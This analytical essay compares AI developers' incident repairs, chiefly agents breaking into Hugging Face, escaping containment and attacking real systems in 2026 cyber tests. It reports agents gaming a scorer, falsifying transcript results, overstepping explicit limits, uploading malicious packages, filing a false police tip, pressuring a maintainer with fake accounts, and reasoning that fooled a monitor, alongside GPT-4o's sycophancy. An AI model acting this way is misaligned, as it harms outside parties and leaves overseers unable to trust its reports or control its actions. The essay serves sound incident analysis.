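The investigators concluded that the agents had attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool an automated scorer, which the agents wrongly believed would also check how they had got their answers. OpenAI had first reported that the agents were after the test's solutions, but within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the answer to any task. If OpenAI had relied on its first explanation, it might have locked away the solutions and left the agents with the same reason to break in.

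Agents also tried to falsify the records of their actions. They planted false results in at least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, although all the cases the investigators found were small tests and easy to spot. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), agents only rarely seemed to want to deceive people.

OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. That is hard to reconcile with the false results in METR's transcripts, unless the monitors use a different record. Whether they do matters because the August plan depends heavily on monitoring.

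The agents had instructions to attack each target in one specified way, with a warning that other methods would fail. Many recognised that attacking Hugging Face was out of bounds and did it anyway. This was misalignment rather than a mistake by the definition used in model forensics, so clearer instructions alone seem like a weak fix.

In early experiments, OpenAI found that running a model with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT could reduce its tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym by more than a hundredfold. If 700 agents would otherwise have attacked, a hundredfold reduction would leave about seven, and those seven could share what they found with others.

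### What the investigators could not examine

METR had proposed a wider inquiry in July, according to The Decoder. Companies would log every incident of this kind and investigate the worst ones in depth. Investigators could establish basic facts quickly in a narrower first inquiry, and later retrain a model with parts of the training data removed to see which parts had caused the behaviour.

METR published the proposal on 28 July and reached its agreement with OpenAI the next day. The agreement covered seven questions, six of them close to ones in the proposal, but it left out three topics that matter a great deal in deciding how much to repair:

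- Whether the behaviour was part of a broader pattern, which would show how far to look for the same problem. METR's list of 44 earlier cases gives some reason to ask.
- Whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.
- How the behaviour arose in training and how to fix it, which a developer needs to know to repair similar causes.

The agreement also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and planned repairs. METR's report therefore can't tell readers whether the August plan is adequate.

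The investigators also couldn't run the main model, because OpenAI had encrypted it and cut off access even for its own researchers. This made sense as containment, but it kept the investigators from replaying the incident to find out why the agents acted as they did. A developer could avoid this problem by keeping a copy that investigators can run under strict isolation.

Because the transcripts were so long, the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, do much of the reading. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and that it made errors they didn't catch for some time. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions except where the report notes this, but admits that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators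 affected some of its judgments.

Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, argue that three people could not adequately investigate the incident in six days. They object that OpenAI chose the investigators, decided what they saw and will decide what to do about the findings. They also point out that the agents' activity began weeks before the period under investigation and continued well after it.

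The most serious gap may be the events of 19 July, when agents gained administrator control of an OpenAI research cluster and read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys. Some of that day's activity came from a different unreleased model in the same family as Astra, the company's next major model.

OpenAI investigated this itself and reported no effect on customers, so the outcome was less severe than that of the Hugging Face break-in. Judged beforehand, it may have been just as severe, given what agents could have done with that access.

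### OpenAI's defence

OpenAI didn't have to allow an outside investigation. It invited the investigators back twice when they needed more data, shared transcripts that it says were unredacted, and gave them free use of its models for the analysis. METR took no payment and thinks the investigation sets an excellent precedent.

The company also says that the main model was a research prototype it never planned to release, and that customers' agents run with protections that were missing from the test and would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. This is more reassuring about its products than about its research, where the most capable models often run first and with fewer safeguards.

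OpenAI's accounts of the missed warnings differ slightly. Its technical report says some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while its blog post of the same day says they should have. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that the company left out the exact prompt it gave the agents.

### Pauses, disclosures and safety cases

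The break-in was one of several reasons for OpenAI's August pause. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, also cites early evidence that Astra might reach the level of cyberattack ability that the company classes as critical. The newsletter thezvi quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, telling the journalist Alex Heath that another reason was the "various degrees of misalignment" that unreleased models were showing.

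OpenAI stopped training Astra for two weeks and moved staff to security, safety and alignment work. It kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer, until it had more evidence from smaller runs that its safeguards worked and its models were aligned. Tying the end of an interim measure to evidence is sensible, although OpenAI hasn't said how much evidence would be enough.

Outside researchers brought another episode to light in September. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that they had found roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a dormant German wiki for software developers, which had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. OpenAI admitted that it hadn't disclosed the episode and promised a framework for reporting misaligned behaviour. Anyone who judged the August plan before then had an incomplete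 list of incidents.

On 20 September a research model in training got limited internet access despite the new network controls. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *OpenAI自曝模型失控险情* (2026) that OpenAI's monitoring detected the access. The company then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. In July it had resumed testing two days after discovering that agents had taken over a server, and it had taken a week to learn of the break-in that followed.

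The August repairs therefore hadn't closed every way out, but this time OpenAI noticed the problem much sooner and stopped for longer. One escape is too little evidence to judge how well the new controls work overall. They may have blocked many other attempts, and OpenAI hasn't said how often its models try to escape.

TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that a kill switch also failed. By November, OpenAI had a central system that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a halt order, without relying on each research job to shut itself down. Output also stops if the central system breaks. OpenAI also trains its most advanced models without live internet access. It tests its strongest models by having them try to break out or contact other isolated agents. The second test repeats what agents did on the package server in May.

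OpenAI has also begun to require a broader kind of evidence. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which it published on 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any advanced reinforcement learning run. Ideally, these would be safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments that a system's risks are acceptable. The early guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and investigations of misalignment incidents. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, extends the company's safeguards beyond research to internal use and public release, with a review before a model moves to the next stage.

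A strict safety case would come closer to equal-severity repair than anything in the August plan, because the developer would have to either fix each serious known issue or argue that it is tolerable, whether or not it had caused an incident. As with NASA's waivers, someone would have to check the argument. OpenAI describes full safety cases as an aspiration and accepts that they will be harder to make rigorous for AI than for aircraft or nuclear plants.

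## How other AI companies sized their fixes

OpenAI had fixed more than the cause of a failure once before, in spring 2025, after ChatGPT became too flattering. That failure involved no hacking or agents, but it is still comparable with later ones at xAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. The comparison covers what failed, what staff already knew, what they changed, and what happened next.

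### The flattering GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users and also endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. On 27 April OpenAI changed the model's instructions to limit the damage, and on 28 April it began restoring the previous version.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the model's sycophancy to several changes that had each looked good in isolation. One rewarded the model for answers that users marked with a thumbs-up. Together, the changes weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting the sycophancy.

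OpenAI staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but the launch process had no test for it. Some expert testers reported that the update felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because the results of the standard tests and a trial with a small number of users looked good. The company later admitted that releasing the update was a mistake.

OpenAI dealt with the cause by withdrawing the update and adding a sycophancy test. It also decided that hallucination, deception, reliability and personality problems could each block a launch, even when the only evidence was a tester's impression. Until then, it had used its hallucination and deception tests mostly to track progress. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the shorter of OpenAI's two statements, published a few days before the other, had already included a plan to test for problems beyond sycophancy. Willison (2025), a software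 developer who writes about language models, found the first statement thin but compared the second to a good outage postmortem.

Of the 2025 cases, OpenAI's response comes closest to fixing every known issue that looked as serious beforehand, because it applied a stricter standard to problems that had not caused the incident. But that standard was for future launches. The restored GPT-4o still made things up, and OpenAI didn't promise to fix that before letting people use it again.

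The wider part of the repair also took time. In May 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that its research on emotional reliance (users depending too heavily on the chatbot) was not yet part of its launch process. It did not announce until late October that it was adding emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for new models. Outsiders can't easily tell whether the new rule has ever stopped a launch, because they seldom hear about updates that a company decides not to release.

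### Grok's repeated failures

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, makes the chatbot Grok, which answers posts on the social network X. In February 2025 users discovered that Grok's instructions told it to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI executive blamed an employee who had changed the instructions without approval, and the company reversed the change.

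In May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI again blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions. This time it published the instructions, required a review before any employee could change them, and set up a 24-hour monitoring team.

In July, Grok praised Hitler in public replies. xAI traced this to an update to the software around the model. For 16 hours, the update had fed Grok outdated instructions, including one to match the tone of the post it was answering, so it copied extremists. xAI removed the old code and restructured the system.

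Around the start of 2026, people on X used Grok to turn photographs of real women and children into sexualised images. The company first limited image generation on X to paying subscribers and later blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothing.

xAI's three incidents did not all have the same cause. May was a recurrence of February, since xAI gave nearly the same explanation for both. July was only similar. Bad instructions again reached the live product without anyone catching them, but they came through a software update, which a review of prompt edits might miss. A similar-cause repair after May would have covered every route by which instructions reach Grok.

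The images had little to do with the earlier incidents. The tool did what users asked, and nobody had slipped in a bad instruction. The only cause this incident plausibly shares with the others is that xAI tested its products too little before release, which, like "the agent is badly aligned", is too broad to be a useful root cause. Fixing every known issue of equal severity in July might have caught the problem, since sexualised pictures of real people were a well-known danger of image tools. That depends on whether xAI had listed the danger and what severity it had assigned, which outsiders don't know.

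### Three faults in Claude's servers

In August and early September 2025, users complained that Anthropic's model, Claude, had become worse. In a postmortem that September, Anthropic identified three separate faults that had overlapped in time. One sent some requests to servers set up for much longer documents, affecting 16% of requests to one model in the worst hour. Another made Claude insert Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third sometimes made it leave out the most likely next word.

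Engineers had noticed a problem similar to the third fault in December 2024 and added a workaround. In August they removed it because they believed they had fixed the underlying cause. This exposed a deeper fault in the compiler, the program that translates their code for the chips. The narrow workaround had worked for eight months, but it had also hidden the compiler fault.

Anthropic fixed or reversed each of the three changes that caused the problem. It also made its quality tests more sensitive and began running them continuously on its live servers, which can catch faults unrelated to those three. This approach suits a company that can undo a bad change within hours, but it would be less effective against a fault that does permanent harm the first time it occurs.

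### Anthropic's search of 141,006 test runs

OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July 2026, which led Anthropic to find its own next set of incidents. Two days later, Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests and began checking past ones for models that had reached the internet from supposedly sealed environments. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found three incidents across six runs.

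Each run was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model has to break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Claude was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the exercises.

In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. In another, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Fifteen real systems installed it within about an hour, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's systems. In the sixth run, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one before it concluded that the target was real and stopped.

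Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. Anthropic counted only runs in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet, so this isn't the rate for all its tests.

Anthropic at first called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (a harness is the software that runs a test). If that had been the whole explanation, closing the internet connection would have been enough. Within weeks the company changed its mind, and it wrote in its fuller assessment of 9 September that it had relied too heavily on what the models stated about their own beliefs.

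Researchers arrived at the new explanation largely by rerunning the models. When they made it clearer to Mythos 5 that the systems were real, it acknowledged possible harm more often but kept attacking. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that it was allowed to attack. It attacked much less often once researchers added clues that nobody had authorised this. Better instructions might therefore have helped a lot with Opus 4.7 but little with Mythos 5, although both models had got out through the same open connection.

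Anthropic now blames two failings in the models as well as the open connection. One is biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it continue. The other is recklessness, a willingness to do harm in order to finish a narrow task.

### What Anthropic already had on record

Anthropic had already described milder cases of both failings in its system cards, the documents it publishes about each new model. Claude Fable 5 had reasoned its way to fixing prices in a business simulation, and Claude Mythos Preview had searched a computer's running processes for users' credentials. Anthropic had also reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 sent emails without permission, according to NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception*.

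Anthropic writes that the incidents changed its view of "how severe the consequences of these known alignment failure modes can be". So it now thinks it underrated at least the consequences of two issues it already knew about. Some of that may be hindsight, but not all of it, because there is also evidence that Mythos 5 keeps attacking when told about possible harm. A developer that has underrated two issues has good reason to recheck the others it rated in the same way, starting with the rest of the behaviour in those system cards. Anthropic's list of changes from August doesn't include such a recheck.

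While collecting transcripts for METR in August, Anthropic found a batch of runs with internet access that the first search had missed. The batch included a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Opus 4.6. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, more than 3,000 times as many as before. A first pass flagged 9.2 million of them, which Claude reviewed, finding no other case as severe as the four.

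The September assessment also described more harm than the July report. In July, Anthropic wrote that Opus 4.7 had extracted credentials and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of live data. In September, it added that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. A company that decided how much to fix based on the harm known in the first week would have relied on an incomplete account.

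### Repairs before and after July

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) describes the main repairs. The company paused outside cyber tests of unreleased models, briefly paused its own, and held back riskier training environments for several weeks. Meanwhile, it built a classifier that blocks attempts to escape a test, ends the task and alerts a person. It also moved high-risk tests to stronger isolation and extended its monitoring to most other work agents do inside the company.

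Outside testers also have new rules. Before each test, they must check that the environment is sealed and that the task can be solved, because agents facing an impossible task tend to look for a way round it. They must also phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet". Claude had been told only that it had no access, so when it got online it had reason to doubt that anything it saw was real.

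These fixes are similar-cause repair, since they cover training and internal tests that had produced none of the incidents but could plausibly fail in the same way.

Anthropic had made the broadest repair earlier, without an incident prompting it. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month because staff were producing new ones faster than they could check them. It flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for faults such as rewarding cheating, setting impossible tasks or being misconfigured, and put each one back only after fixing it. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, with strict criteria to meet before they returned to their old jobs.

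This is close to equal-severity repair within that one category, since Anthropic fixed every environment it had flagged without waiting for one to cause harm. The fixes didn't prevent the incidents, partly because Anthropic overlooked tests in its security work, especially those run by outside partners. Human reviewers had also dismissed some correct warnings about training environments as false alarms. Fixing every flagged issue doesn't help with issues that were never flagged or were wrongly dismissed.

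Anthropic suspects that the flawed environments that remained contributed to the incidents. To test this, it trained a model on 80 real environments in which cheating was possible. In simulations, that model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other companies' systems, while Anthropic's released models never misbehaved to the same degree. The experiment shows that such environments can cause this kind of behaviour, but not that they did so in Mythos 5. Anthropic searched that model's training for the source of its biased reasoning and found no single root cause.

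In a simulated copy of the exercise, the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 still took a severely harmful action about 30% of the time, down from about 80% for Mythos 5. If real exercises went the same way, a company that ran ten with an open connection should expect a severely harmful action in about three of them. Anthropic attributes the improvement to updated training, but it began overhauling its training environments months before July, so the improvement can't all be a response to the incidents.

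On the old transcripts, the new monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught this behaviour. Another set, which reviews a model's written reasoning afterwards, missed the PyPI attack because Mythos 5's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. OpenAI's August plan also depends heavily on monitoring what agents write, so it may have the same weakness.

### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

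A month later, Anthropic disclosed more unintended actions, on ordinary websites. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups them into four kinds: running commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitting sensitive forms, accessing data behind a fee or an access token, and using link shorteners to evade a tool's limits. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic found minimal harm and considered the behaviour much less severe than the earlier incidents.

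Such an event can go unnoticed for weeks. On 18 July Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page belonged to the Philadelphia police, and the model filled in a form indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police learned of this only when Anthropic told them in the week of the disclosure, more than 11 weeks later. They found the tip in the records of the website, which had marked it as spam and never passed it on.

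The spam filter blocked the tip, so the outcome was trivial. The airline method rates an incident by the most credible harm it could have caused. If the tip had got through, it would probably have wasted a detective's time or given a family false hope, which is still far less serious than breaking into a company. But the model was working on random pages, so the next form could have belonged to an emergency service.

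Anthropic's response was much larger than the harm. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company cut live web access for its internal evaluations, not just those that involve hacking or government sites, and began changing its training to make such behaviour less likely. Cutting web access is a broad interim measure. The training change is a similar-cause repair, because Anthropic thinks most of the cases come from one habit, which it calls persistence, where Claude works around a restriction when it should stop.

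The model sent the tip before Anthropic made the August repairs, so it wasn't a failure of those repairs, even though the news came in October. The fourth cybersecurity incident happened in January but was disclosed in September. A count of failures after a fix has to use the date of each event, which companies don't always give.

The September search would not have settled this either. It covered many tests unrelated to hacking, but Anthropic reported only that it had found nothing as severe as the four incidents. A false tip is much less severe than those, as are most of the small, frequent events that could help a lab estimate how often its agent ignores a limit.

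### The UK AI Security Institute's test

In AISI's own incident, also in July 2026, the institute deliberately gave the models internet access, to match the tools a real attacker would have, and switched off their cyber safeguards. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond the limits of the test in nine of 43 runs, or 21%. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports 19 attempts by the models to hack outsiders.

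In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. This was both an incident and a near miss by the definitions used here, and one person's judgment played an important part in stopping it.

The Record reported that AISI said its design choices had "to some degree" enabled the incident, but that it had not anticipated behaviour this severe. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests and, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, searched about 40,000 old transcripts for similar behaviour it had missed.

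UK AISI also named three changes to make before resuming those tests: tighter control of internet access, live monitoring of tests, and a review of how it designs them. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (UK AISI, 1 October 2026) reports that all three were in place and that most testing could resume. The changes apply to AISI's tests in general, so they are similar-cause repair too.

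However, AISI could repair only the environment where Mythos 5 ran, because only Anthropic could retrain the model. Both organisations published studies of the model's behaviour on 23 October. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) explains that the institute examined the model as well as its own security because people increasingly leave models to carry out long tasks without supervision. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the scenario in simulation and found that Mythos 5 often decided, for reasons that didn't hold up, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models gave similar but less pronounced results.

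The two bodies agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they disagree about why newer models behaved better. Newer models may have been trained better, or they may more often recognise a test. If they behave well only when they suspect a test, the drop from 80% to 30% in Anthropic's simulation overstates how much the repairs improved behaviour in real use. But Anthropic also found that the newer models in that simulation took harmful actions only after stating that nothing was real.

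UK AISI also turned the incident into a test for other companies' models. Its paper *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that OpenAI's model carried out such attacks more often than its predecessors, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. This suggests that the changes OpenAI made over the summer had not removed the behavior from its next model. The result doesn't mean that customers' agents behave this way, because the researchers had switched off Astra's cyber classifiers.

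### Comparing the repairs

The labels in the middle column are an interpretation, as they were for OpenAI's measures. The last column shows whether any later events count against the repair.

| Case | Repair it most resembles | Evidence against the repair |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | Cause-only, plus a partly equal-severity rule for launches | Little either way, since blocked launches stay private |
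| Grok, May 2025 | Cause-only | Some: bad instructions arrived by another route in July |
| Grok, July 2025 | Cause-only | Weak: the image abuse had a different cause |
| Claude's servers, 2025 | Cause-only, with broader testing | Unclear |
| Anthropic's cyber tests, July 2026 | Similar-cause | Weak: the false tip came before the repairs |
| Anthropic's web actions, October 2026 | Similar-cause, with a broad interim measure | Too early to judge |
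| AISI's test, July 2026 | Similar-cause, for the test environment only | Too early to judge |

The table's seven cases, from four organisations, are too few to show that AI developers moved from narrow to wider repairs between 2025 and 2026. The later failures were also more alarming, and the companies were watching one another, so the later repairs may have been wider because of the pressure of one summer.

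Most of these accounts come from the organisations that had the incidents. Anthropic takes up much of the table partly because it searched its old records and published what it found. Comparing companies by number of incidents would unfairly favour those that never searched.

Comparing models' behaviour before and after a repair doesn't isolate the repair's effect either. By the time anyone can measure the result, the company has usually also replaced the model, added monitors and restricted the agents' access, and any of these could explain fewer incidents over the next few months.

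No company has published the list of known issues it had before its failure, with severity ratings, and this is the biggest gap in the evidence. System cards are the nearest substitute, because they are dated and describe bad behaviour that had not yet done much harm. A researcher could ask people who don't know about the incidents to rate each behaviour in the cards Anthropic published before July 2026, then trace what the company did about those rated as serious as recklessness. This would miss whatever Anthropic left out of the cards, but it would test equal-severity repair more directly than anything in the table.

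A company's private list of known issues may also be incomplete. Anthropic admits that its pre-release tests gave no warning of misalignment this severe. They had never included a hacking exercise that gave mixed signs of being real and couldn't be solved within the limits set for it. Anthropic has since added one, and thinks its tests probably have other gaps.

In September Anthropic also announced an agreement for METR to investigate the four incidents independently. The agreement gave METR an initial eight weeks, compared with the six days investigators spent at OpenAI, and allowed Anthropic's staff to share confidential information. METR could therefore ask staff how they had rated recklessness and other known issues before July, which outsiders can't work out from the system cards.
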